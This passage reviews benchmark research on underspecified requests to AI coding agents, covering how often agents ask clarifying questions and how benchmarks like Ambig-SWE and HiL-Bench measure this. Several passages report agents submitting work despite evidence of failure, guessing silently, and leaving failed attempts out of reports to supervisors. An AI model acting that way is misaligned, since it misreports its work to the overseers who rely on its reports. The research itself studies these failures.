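Zhou and colleagues ran three harnesses with six models each, twice on every task, for 5,868 runs in all. The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination of harness and model resolved 49.7%. A judge model then compared the record of each failed run with the reference answers and picked the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. In 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination, the agent first went wrong by failing to recover an implicit requirement. This was the most common failure for most combinations. Poor planning accounted for 5.5% to 17.8% of runs, and coding errors for 7.4%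 to 37.4%. The judge chose the same stage as human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failed runs.

The harness made a large difference to how often runs failed on requirements. With the same DeepSeek model, Codex resolved 40.5% of tasks and Claude Code 39.3%, but requirement failures accounted for 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's. Since both harnesses worked on the same issues, Claude Code's higher rate cannot be due to the issues alone.

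The main problem with SWE-RPG is that its reference answers draw partly on the finished patch and the discussion around it, which the agents could not see. Some of the 4.53 points may record decisions that the maintainers made only while reviewing the code, which no reader of the original issue could have known. A careful reader could have worked out others, probably including the one about comma-separated files. Zhou and colleagues do not separate the two kinds, so their average is not a count of blocking gaps.

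Most of the points probably were not blocking. If an agent had a 50% chance of getting each of 4.53 independent points right, and the tests checked them all, it would pass only about 4% of the time. The agents did far better, so either they could infer many of the points or the tests did not depend on them.

The scoring also undercounts coding errors relative to requirement failures, because a run with both counts only as a requirement failure, which comes earlier. A stronger test would give the agents the missing requirements and measure how many of the failed tasks they then solved. SWE-RPG did not include this test, and its agents had nobody to ask.

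### Gaps behind passing results

The audits of SWE-bench mostly looked for tests that demand too much. When tests demand too little, an agent can fill a gap wrongly and still pass. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks. One agent wrote new tests for things the task description required, kept those that the official solution passed, and ran them on the patch under review. Another agent then checked that the description required the tested behaviour. Overall, 34.4% of the patches violated a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators had written its tasks and tests from scratch to avoid such problems.

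These violations show weak tests and careless agents, and in most cases the request was clear enough. Yao and colleagues blame the description instead of the patch if no sentence in the description states the requirement and more than half of the models skip it. In one DeepSWE task, the user can list output formats and the files to write them to, with a colon between each format and its file. The description does not make clear what should happen when a file name itself contains a colon. The official solution handles this case, but many of the agents' patches don't, and no test checks it.

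The rule counts a requirement as absent from the description if most of the models miss it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong. Models may notice a requirement but skip it because tests have never rewarded the extra work, or they may all misread the description in the same way.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few patches per task and reusing the resulting tests on all the others. The full audit had accepted about half of the 1,863 patches that this method rejected. They attribute this disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions. If they are right, gaps are common even in tasks that experts wrote specifically for testing agents.

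### Issues assigned to an agent

Sayagh (2025), in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, studied real requests to a coding agent. GitHub's Copilot can take an issue, write the code and open a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers merge or reject. Sayagh collected 3,180 of these pull requests and had GPT-5-mini score the issue behind each one from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria.

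Maintainers merged more of Copilot's pull requests when the issue was clear. The merge rate was 8.38 percentage points higher for issues that scored 4 or 5 on avoiding ambiguity than for those that scored lower, and 16.65 points higher for issues that contained all the information needed to act on them. Sayagh also found that maintainers merged 77.11% of the pull requests from the 118 issues that scored well on all the criteria associated with higher merge rates, and 45.91% of those from the 292 issues that scored poorly on all of them.

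Clear writing may not be the cause, because a simple task is easier both to describe and to code. Issues with good steps for reproducing a bug had a merge rate 11.53 points lower than the rest, which strongly suggests this kind of confounding. The steps are very unlikely to have made Copilot's work worse. More likely, people write them out for difficult bugs. Merging is also an imperfect measure of success, since maintainers may reject correct code for a feature they no longer want.

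Even so, nearly half of Copilot's work on the poorest issues was good enough to merge. Copilot must often have found what it needed in the project or made a guess that the maintainers could accept. A vague issue is therefore weak evidence that missing information will block the work.

### Human and model annotators

Several of these studies used language models to read the issues, and models tend to flag fewer gaps than people do. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged 49 more tasks to be broken than the agents did. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly in *SWE-rebench V2*, testing various models and instructions against the developers' scores from SWE-bench. They did this to choose a method for filtering out vague issues from a set of tasks for training coding agents. The filter used three models and cut the set from 41,349 tasks to 33,049.

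When a model flagged an issue as underspecified, the developers usually had too. Precision was between 59% and 92%, and mostly above 75%. But the models found only 5 to 40% of the issues the developers had flagged. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a precision of 83% and a recall of 16%.

This is partly because an issue counted as underspecified if just one developer in three objected, so a model that sided with the other two would be marked wrong. One version of the instructions also showed the judge the official patch and its tests, and recall fell from 24% to 10%, perhaps because an issue looks clearer to a reader who already knows the answer. Badertdinov and colleagues chose this version for their filter because it had the highest precision of those they compared. The set therefore probably still contains many issues that a developer would have questioned, and the 8,300 discarded tasks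 include some that an agent could have used to practise noticing missing information.

In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on descriptions of research methods, which a reader might want to turn into code. They collected 163 real gaps, 121 from questions people had asked on GitHub about published methods and 42 from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. Someone had run into each gap, and the missing detail later came to light.

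The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones. Two human annotators agreed 92% of the time about which descriptions were ready to implement. At the model's error rates, if one description in ten were incomplete, fewer than one in five of the descriptions it rejected would actually be incomplete.

The model did worse when it had to say what was missing. It named the right gap in 16.0% of cases and an unrelated problem in about two-thirds. The paper's headline score is lower, at 9.6%, because the model must also classify the gap correctly and each category has equal weight. The task is somewhat artificial, since the model gets one guess and a different but reasonable objection counts as wrong. Human evaluators still did substantially better on a sample of 50. Once the model was told what the gap was, it proposed an adequate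 question or search about 80% of the time, so its main weakness was finding the gap.

The models in this test saw only the description. An agent with access to the code might do better, because it could try to build the method and see where it got stuck. But a program can run even when the description left out needed information. In a smaller trial with 20 planted gaps, 45% of the programs written from the incomplete descriptions passed all their tests, but only 30% implemented the intended detail.

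### Why there is no single figure

| Material | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,699 SWE-bench issues | 38.3% | Issues that at least one of three developers found too vague |
| 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | At least 16.4% | Tasks with serious faults that survived the first screening |
| 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% | Broken tasks of any kind, according to agents or engineers |
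| 41,349 candidate training tasks | 20.1% | Tasks that a filter of model judges removed as unclear |
| 5,868 SWE-RPG runs | 24.5–46.0% | Runs that failed because the agent missed an implicit requirement |

None of these five figures measures the share of requests with a blocking gap, and averaging them would only combine their different errors. The SWE-bench figure covers issues that were hard to understand as written, including some that the repository might have clarified. The figures for Verified and Pro include details that matter only because a test checks them. SWE-RPG counts runs instead of requests, and one difficult issue can account for up to 36 runs.

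The sample is also unusual. Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests, and only 2.7% came with both tests and a linked issue. Benchmarks of this kind contain only problems that somebody understood well enough to fix. Excluding issues too vague to act on would make gaps look rarer than they are. On the other hand, project members can leave a lot unsaid because they share years of context. A person briefing an agent might take more care and leave fewer gaps. The audits do not show which effect is larger.

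A better estimate would start with a random sample of the requests people give to agents. Reviewers would need access to the repository as it stood when each request was made, but not to the eventual patch. They would also have to ask the requester whether each apparent gap affected what counted as a correct solution.

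## Experiments that remove information from a complete task

Audits can show that an issue lacks information, but they rarely show how an agent would have performed with the missing detail. To measure this, experimenters take a task that agents can solve, delete part of the request and keep the deleted text as an answer key.

Researchers can then run the same task under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent sees the complete request. In the hidden condition, it sees the shortened request and cannot ask questions. In the interactive condition, it sees the shortened request and can question a simulated user who has the full one. Suppose an agent gets the accounts export right 60 times in 100 when the issue includes the cut-off, 20 times when the cut-off is missing, and 50 times when it can ask. Removing the cut-off led to 40 fewer successes, and letting the agent ask recovered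 30 of them.

This comparison measures how much an answer helps the agent, but not whether the agent can tell when it needs one. To test that, the experimenter has to mix complete and incomplete requests and let the agent choose whether to ask.

### What asking recovers

For Ambig-SWE, first posted in 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified so that a coding agent would understand the general problem in each but could not solve it. In the interactive condition, they told the agent in its prompt that the user was holding back useful details and required it to ask for them, in no more than three rounds.

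They tested four models from 2024 (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V2) and two from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder). All six are now several generations old, and other experiments have since tested newer models.

Every model resolved significantly more issues when it could ask questions, but still significantly fewer than with the full issue. The largest relative improvement was 74%, which would take a model from resolving 20 issues in 100 to about 35. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of issues and Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 26.8%. The figures for Qwen 3 Coder (46%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.8%) are less certain because they differ between versions of the paper.

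Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their scores on the full issues, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama. These percentages overstate how much asking helped, because they include issues that the model could solve without any answers. In the export example, an agent that never asked would still reach a third of its full score.

The simulated user also knew more than the person who wrote the issue, because it had the developers' later discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of issues when it obtained the file locations and 37.9% when it did not, though it obtained them on only 9% of issues. This part of the benefit came from information that an agent can find by searching.

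In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) withheld both advantages. They began the same 500 tasks with a short message based on the issue's title, and their simulated user knew only the text of the issue. On a sample of 50 tasks, they also made the user unavailable after the opening message.

| Model | Resolved with a user who replies | Resolved from the opening message alone |
|---|---|---|
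| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B version) | 38% | 26% |

The replies helped every model, but the sample is so small that ten percentage points is only five tasks. The agents also did surprisingly well without the replies. GPT-5 resolved 44% of the tasks from little more than a title, so on those tasks it either didn't need the missing text or found it in the code, guessed it or remembered it.

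A newer experiment suggests that some of the benefit may come from writing out the requirements rather than from the user's answers. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code from an initial request, from a requirements document that a model had written without asking anyone, and from a document produced by questioning a user. The paper reports that results improved at each step on all three of its source benchmarks, so writing out the requirements helped even when nobody supplied new information. Ambig-SWE has no condition that separates this effect from the value of the answers.

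### Deciding whether to ask

To test detection, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the shortened issue at random and let it choose whether to ask questions. They tried three prompts: a neutral one to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one to check carefully for missing information before starting, and a strong one stating that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter. They counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

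| Model | Encouragement to ask | Accuracy | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a shortened issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Moderate | 74% | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 60% | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 76% | 36% | 10% |
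| Qwen 3 Coder | All three | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when it had the choice, and its accuracy was 50% only because not asking is correct for the full issues. Its good results in the first experiment show that it could use answers, but there the researchers had to add an opening step in which it could only ask questions.

Stronger encouragement to ask questions affected the models differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer gaps under the moderate wording but began to question complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer gaps and questioned fewer complete issues under the strong wording. DeepSeek missed 31% of the shortened issues under the neutral wording and 94% under the strong one. A developer could not safely assume that a prompt tuned on one model would work on another.

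About half of the requests in this test were incomplete. If only 200 of 1,000 tasks were underspecified, then at the error rates above, Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would catch 164 of the 200 (82%) and ask needlessly on 24 of the other 800 (3%).

| Model and encouragement | Underspecified tasks caught | Underspecified tasks missed | Complete tasks questioned | Share of questioned tasks that needed it |
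|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 164 | 36 | 24 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 112 | 88 | 64 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 182 | 18 | 192 | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 would catch the most gaps, but more than half of its interruptions would be unnecessary. If only 50 of the 1,000 tasks were underspecified, the share of justified interruptions would fall to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement and 27% with the neutral wording.

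These calculations assume the full issues are complete. But OpenAI's later audit found that some issues omit behaviour the tests require, so some of the questions counted as needless here may have been good ones.

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes to the request to test whether agents would ask for clarification. Their agents build models that predict one column of a table from the others, instead of fixing software. Each of the 112 tasks has a complete version and an altered one.

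In 51 of the pairs, the altered version does not make clear which column to predict. One task, for example, asks for a forecast of bicycle rentals, stored in the original data as `count`. The altered version renames this column `val_1`, adds a decoy named `val_2` and asks the agent to predict "value". The decoy contains the same values in a different order, and the researchers tried to make it as easy to predict as the real column. Six methods of picking the right column, including three that used language models, produced results consistent with guessing. In the other 61 pairs, the altered version omits how the predictions will be scored, so the agent may not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

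When the agents had nobody to ask, the five models predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. The final answer presented the choice of column as an assumption the user could correct in at most 4% of runs. In the records of their work, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged the missing information in 64% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 30%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. Better detection would not have fixed the runs in which the agent noticed the missing information but guessed without telling the user. When the scoring rule was missing, by contrast, no model explicitly noted its absence in any run.

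The researchers then let the agents ask one question before starting, under two sets of instructions. The permissive instructions simply allowed a question. The conservative instructions told agents to ask only if they could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell below gives the share of altered tasks on which the agent asked a question, followed by the share of complete tasks on which it did.

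| Model | Instructions | Unclear column | Unclear scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Permissive | 98% / 51% | 100% / 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conservative | 94% / 0% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Permissive | 94% / 65% | 100% / 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | Conservative | 33% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Permissive | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conservative | 67% / 2% | 5% / 5% |

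Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and instructions was reliable on both kinds of task. This slightly understates the performance of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which under the conservative instructions caught most of the gaps and never questioned a complete task. The sample is small, though, and a model that asked needlessly 5% of the time could also have questioned none of the complete tasks by chance.

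Not asking about scoring was also less risky for GPT-5.4 than it might seem. Without being told the rule, it optimised for the intended one in 72% of runs, and its average score fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Removing a column name lowered its score much more, from 0.61 to 0.32, and letting it ask questions raised the score to 0.52. Yet under the conservative instructions it asked about the column only a third of the time.

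### What makes a question useful

An agent can ask questions and still learn little from them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much each agent learned by representing its knowledge of the task before and after the conversation as vectors and measuring the distance between them. Claude Sonnet 4 learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder (0.171 versus 0.179) while asking fewer questions (an average of 4.03 versus 6.02). The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to explore the code before asking.

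Exploring first is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Qwen's prompt required it to ask questions before doing any other work, so it could not explore first. The measure also treats all information as equally useful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information by this measure, but Sonnet resolved far more issues.

It also mattered whether the user could answer the question. In one issue, a class in the astronomy library Astropy failed to copy documentation for certain attributes. DeepSeek asked whether any existing tests demonstrated the problem, and Llama asked about workarounds, but the user could answer neither question. On another Astropy issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing and learned its name, `Header.fromstring`. Someone who reports a bug can usually describe what went wrong, but may know nothing about the project's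 tests.

Long lists of questions can also fail because the user answers only some of them. In one case that King and Flanigan describe, the right fix was to raise an error when a function received improper input. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions. GPT-5 sent a long list, and the simulated user answered only two of the questions. GPT-5 did not repeat its unanswered question about improper input, and wrote code that ignored such input instead of raising an error.

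A concrete proposal can work better than an open question. In another task, an agent proposed that a function should convert any collection it received into a set. The simulated user replied that anything other than a set or an empty value should cause an error. Because the agent had stated its guess, the user could correct it before it affected the code.

That agent used a method designed by King and Flanigan, in which it lists the details it needs, marks those it does not know and fills them in by exploring or asking. Across four models, it resolved an average of 46.9% of tasks, compared with 44.1% for an agent based on Ambig-SWE's prompt and 32.9% for an ordinary harness, which rarely asked for information. Every task in Dialogue-SWEBench begins incomplete, however, so the benchmark tests whether agents ask and how well they use the answers, but not whether they refrain from asking when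 a task is already complete.

*ClarEval* is even further from testing that decision. It makes three ambiguous versions of each of 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. All 2,250 requests are therefore ambiguous, and the instructions encourage agents to clarify them. *ClarEval* concludes from leading agents' high scores that detecting ambiguity is largely solved for standard tasks, but its design cannot support this conclusion because an agent that treated every request as ambiguous would never be wrong.

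This experiment is better evidence about how efficiently agents ask. In conversations with a scripted user, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints, averaging 1.5 turns per constraint. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and averaged 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one detail and identify the next only after the user replied. The turn count covers only the constraints that an agent recovered, which favours agents that find only a few obvious ones. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the constraints.

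*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the model more freedom to decide whether to ask questions. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. At every turn, the model had to either return finished code or ask one question. Problems were missing 1.65 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, many about the wrong things. When a problem was missing two details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better and asked slightly fewer questions.

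Their main measure of question quality rewards early questions. A question that uncovers a new gap at turn *i* earns

1 / log₂(*i* + 1),

so a useful question is worth 1 point at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The score is the total divided by the most the model could have earned in the number of turns it used, up to the number of gaps. A model that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then starts coding therefore gets a perfect score, with two gaps still open.

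These results show that models ask too rarely when information is missing, but they do not show whether models would ask unnecessary questions about a complete task. The benchmark also provides 80 complete problems. *CONTRA* (2026), a later study of methods for choosing questions, includes them so that unnecessary questions lower a method's precision.

### What the deletions leave behind

The size of the drop in performance varies greatly between experiments. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o passed 89% of problems with the deleted details supplied and 9% without them. In Fang and colleagues' test, the same model passed 35.0% of the complete problems and 27.2% of the incomplete ones. The model could ask questions in the second test, which must explain part of the difference, but ClarEval also deletes much more, sometimes including the goal itself. Neither drop is a general estimate of how much vague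 requests reduce performance.

Some deletions do not leave the task underdetermined. One problem in ClarifyCodeBench asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators removed an example showing that "ABC" should become "ABCBA", and the model produced a longer palindrome. ClarifyCodeBench attributes this error to the missing example, but the problem statement still asked for the shortest palindrome. In another case, the annotators removed a guarantee that a stack of cards would never be empty. The model wrote code that began with an empty stack, although the remaining text said that the stack held 100 cards. The remaining text was enough to avoid both errors, so asking a question would have been over-asking.

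Ambig-SWE has the opposite problem, because its deletions are so large that they may be easy to spot. On average, the summaries keep about 18% of the words in the original issue and 9% of the specific names. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contain more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts than the summaries do. Some natural issues are just as terse, such as a SymPy issue containing little more than a statement that a certain function needs text output. Still, an agent could score well on Ambig-SWE by asking about every short issue, without understanding what was missing. The full issues also came with the developers' discussion, which made them even easier to tell apart from the summaries.

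The results from ClarifyCodeBench fit this explanation. Its annotators removed only a small part of each problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked very few questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 questioned between 56% and 82% of the summaries in Ambig-SWE, but the tasks and prompts differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive. A direct test would include short issues that are complete and long issues that lack one crucial fact. Length would also help little with gaps that appear only during the work, like those in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark.

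Vijayvargiya and colleagues could not use naturally vague issues, which would avoid the problem, because nobody had written complete versions of them. Without a complete version to compare against, an experimenter cannot tell how much of an improvement came from supplying the missing information.

The simulated users are more patient than real clients, and they already have a definite answer about the missing information. A real client may not have decided what "inactive" means, or may give a wrong answer. Stoisser and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit, although their agents might have recovered more if they could have asked a second question. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) bases its simulated user on behaviour observed in real coding sessions. That should make the conversation more natural, but this user also sees the reference solution, which a real client would not have.

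Finally, a model may already know the deleted text, because the benchmarks draw on public projects and programming contests. If a model remembers the fix, it does well in the hidden condition and the experiment understates the value of asking. When Qwen 3 Coder received a vague summary about two-digit years in dates, it cited internet standards from memory and correctly assumed the cut-off. It may have remembered the project or just known the standards, as a good engineer might.

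A model's memory of the original data can also lead it to the wrong target. In the bicycle task in *Ambig-DS*, the original data has separate columns for casual and registered riders, which add up to the total. Gemini 3 Flash treated `val_1` and `val_2` as those two columns and trained its model to predict their sum. But `val_1` was already the total and `val_2` was the decoy, so their sum was meaningless.

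## Experiments in which the gap appears only during the work

A request can seem complete until the agent opens the code. In the accounts example, an agent might assume that the company has a single definition of "inactive" and find only later that the mailing code uses 30 days and the security code uses 180. Most of the experiments described so far deleted text from the request, so a careful reader could often have noticed the gap before starting. In other experiments, the agent can discover the gap only after doing part of the work.

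A gap that appears late may be recoverable or blocking. *RepoMAS* (2026) presents 270 tasks, including coding tasks, in which running the code or studying the repository reveals requirements missing from the request. Each requirement must be supported by the task's context or discoverable during the work, so these gaps are recoverable. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Ask-F1, tests blocking gaps, where the work reveals that the agent lacks information only a person can supply.

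### How HiL-Bench hides its gaps

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. Annotators planted 1,131 blocking gaps, three to five per task, by changing the request and also the code, the database or its documentation. One database request filters on an "overall" rating, which seems clear until the agent finds seven columns with similar labels. One software request calls for metrics after a scan but doesn't specify whether they should include counts from the database or only the scan's own counters.

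Each gap had to meet seven criteria.

| Criterion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly occur in real work |
| Criticality | Work done without the answer would be wrong or unusable |
| Objectivity | The gap has one exact answer, such as a value or a format |
| Vast search space | The agent cannot get the answer by guessing or by trying every option |
| Independence | The answer to one gap does not give away another |
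| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere that the agent can look |
| Non-contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task |

Auditors reviewed every task in five or six rounds and rejected any gap that failed even one criterion. The researchers also tested each task with reference models and kept it only if the models passed at most 5% of the time without the answers and at least one model came close to 90% with them. The agents' instructions mentioned a knowledgeable colleague and told them to ask about anything they could not resolve themselves, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

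To check that the gaps emerge during the work, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the question tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the business documentation. Its recall fell from 63% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

This is strong evidence that reading the request is not enough, but it covers one model and only SQL tasks. The drop might well be smaller on the software tasks, where contradictions make up 31% of the gaps, compared with 13% on SQL. The rules for questions may also have contributed to the drop, because an agent that has not seen the seven rating columns can ask only a general question about ratings, which the simulated user may reject as too broad.

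### Results on the software tasks

The success rates below are pass@3 scores, and recall and precision are the two components of Ask-F1.

| Model | Success with all answers supplied | Success when the agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
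| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives an average Ask-F1 of 37.4% for software, but the four scores here average 35.9%. A longer table of ten models lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 9% instead of 12%. The paper's headline range, from 4% to 24% when agents must ask, combines software with SQL.

The two GPT models asked too few questions to do well. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.5 questions per software task, and a task had 3.55 gaps on average, so it could have resolved only about 42% of them even if every question had addressed a different gap. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, but most were irrelevant. Claude did much better on SQL, with 62% recall, 62% precision and a 38% success rate. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that software tasks resemble common engineering patterns, so a model always has a plausible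 default available, whereas an undefined business term stands out.

### Three ways to fail

Elfeki and colleagues used a judge model to sort more than 3,600 failures by type. The model's labels were highly consistent when it repeated the sorting, but the researchers checked them against human judgement only by reviewing samples.

The GPT models usually failed without detecting a gap. On SQL, between 76% and 89% of their reasoning failures came from a wrong belief that they applied consistently. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Letting these models ask questions made little difference to this pattern, since an agent doesn't ask about a gap it hasn't detected.

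On SQL tasks where it had no way to ask questions, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", cases in which an agent pursued the wrong objective or invented information. With a question tool available, the figure was 40%. Each percentage is based on only 20 cases. On software tasks, the researchers found no model that described a task as infeasible. Agents submitted patches despite evidence that they had failed, and when the harness prompted GPT-5.3-Codex to reconsider, it would immediately resubmit, several times.

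Even a few cases in which an agent notices a gap but does not raise it show that detecting a gap and acting on it are separate skills. Such an agent needs an instruction, a harness or training that makes it ask or abstain when it is in doubt. HiL-Bench's recall cannot separate the two skills, because it counts a gap that the agent noticed but did not raise the same as one it missed.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured how much an observer could learn about the state of a task from an agent's reports to its user, compared with the full record of its work. Across 37 tasks, accuracy was 40.7 percentage points higher with the full record. The study covers failed attempts and workarounds in general, not just blocking gaps, but it suggests that agents leave much of what they encounter out of their reports to the people supervising them.

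Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical failure on SQL tasks was to ask broad questions that missed the gap. It asked 6.6 questions per task, fewer than half of them relevant. An agent fails this way when it asks for general implementation details but only a single parameter is missing. The pattern did not hold on software tasks, where Gemini asked only 2.7 questions per task, 57% of them relevant, and Claude's questions missed the gap most often. Elfeki and colleagues nevertheless describe each model family's pattern as stable across both kinds of task.

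### Is judgment the bottleneck?

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that these models can do the work but lack the judgment to know when to ask. In support of this, the same model passed 69% of the tasks with the answers supplied and 12% when it had to ask for them. A smaller model that they trained to ask better questions also passed more tasks. But several features of the benchmark make the gap between 69% and 12% especially large.

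The researchers selected tasks that agents almost never pass without the answers. This is sensible in a test of asking because it rules out lucky guesses, but failing to ask would do less damage in ordinary work, where an agent can often infer a missing detail. Scores also depend on ability. GPT-5.4-Pro failed 36% of the software tasks even when it had every answer, so better questions could not have prevented those failures.

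An agent also has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 80% chance of resolving each, it will resolve all four only 41% of the time. At Claude's recall of 35.8%, the chance is below 2% per attempt, or about 5% over three attempts. The same rough calculation gives 1% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 3% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 6% for Gemini, close to their actual scores of 3%, 2% and 7%. Under this rule, a recall of one-third therefore produces roughly the near-total failure seen here. Recall better measures how often these agents ask about what they need, and their pass rates would be much higher on requests with a single gap.

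The question tool lowers the scores too. It rejects any question that matches no planted gap, so a sensible request for confirmation reduces precision. It also rejects some relevant questions. The judge recognises about 91% of them, so an agent that asked four relevant questions would get all four answers at the first try only 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" gives it little reason to. The researchers reduced this problem by adding accepted phrasings until the judge recognised more than 85% of relevant questions on every task.

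The harness matters at least as much. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, some of which strongly discourage or block questions once the agent has started implementing. It then added detailed instructions about when and how to ask, and a separate question tool.

| Model | In the original research harness | In a commercial tool, default settings | In the same tool, with additions |
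|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 7% (Codex) | 53% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 3% (Claude Code) | 15% (Claude Code) |

Small differences between the first column and the others mean little, because the first comes from the original paper and the rest from the follow-up. But a model's judgment isn't fixed if it scores 7% in one setup and 53% in another, so Elfeki and colleagues went too far in calling poor help-seeking a model-level flaw.

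The additions would also be risky outside HiL-Bench. Codex responded mainly to being told that it must ask or fail, and Claude Code to a rule against relying on answers implied by the codebase. These instructions do little harm in HiL-Bench because every task there contains gaps. In ordinary work, the second rule would make an agent ask about recoverable gaps that it should fill itself.

Newer models have narrowed the difference without any of these additions. In early December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, apparently for software and SQL combined. These scores can't be compared with the original paper's, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. Within the leaderboard, though, the best score is nearly double the 41.7% of Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model in the spring. The benchmark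 has no fully specified tasks, so the newer models could be scoring higher because they judge better when to ask or simply because they are more willing to ask.

### Long tasks with one or two details removed

LHAW, the set of shortened tasks by Pu and colleagues, draws on the same source of software tasks, but its omissions do much less harm. Each of its 285 requests lacks one or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. The set includes 100 requests from SWE-bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools, and 85 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. Unlike HiL-Bench, LHAW deliberately includes omissions that agents can work around. Only 31 of the 100 software requests are outcome-critical, meaning that agents failed them in every trial run.

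| Model | Runs in which it asked | Full request | Shortened request, no questions | Shortened request, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

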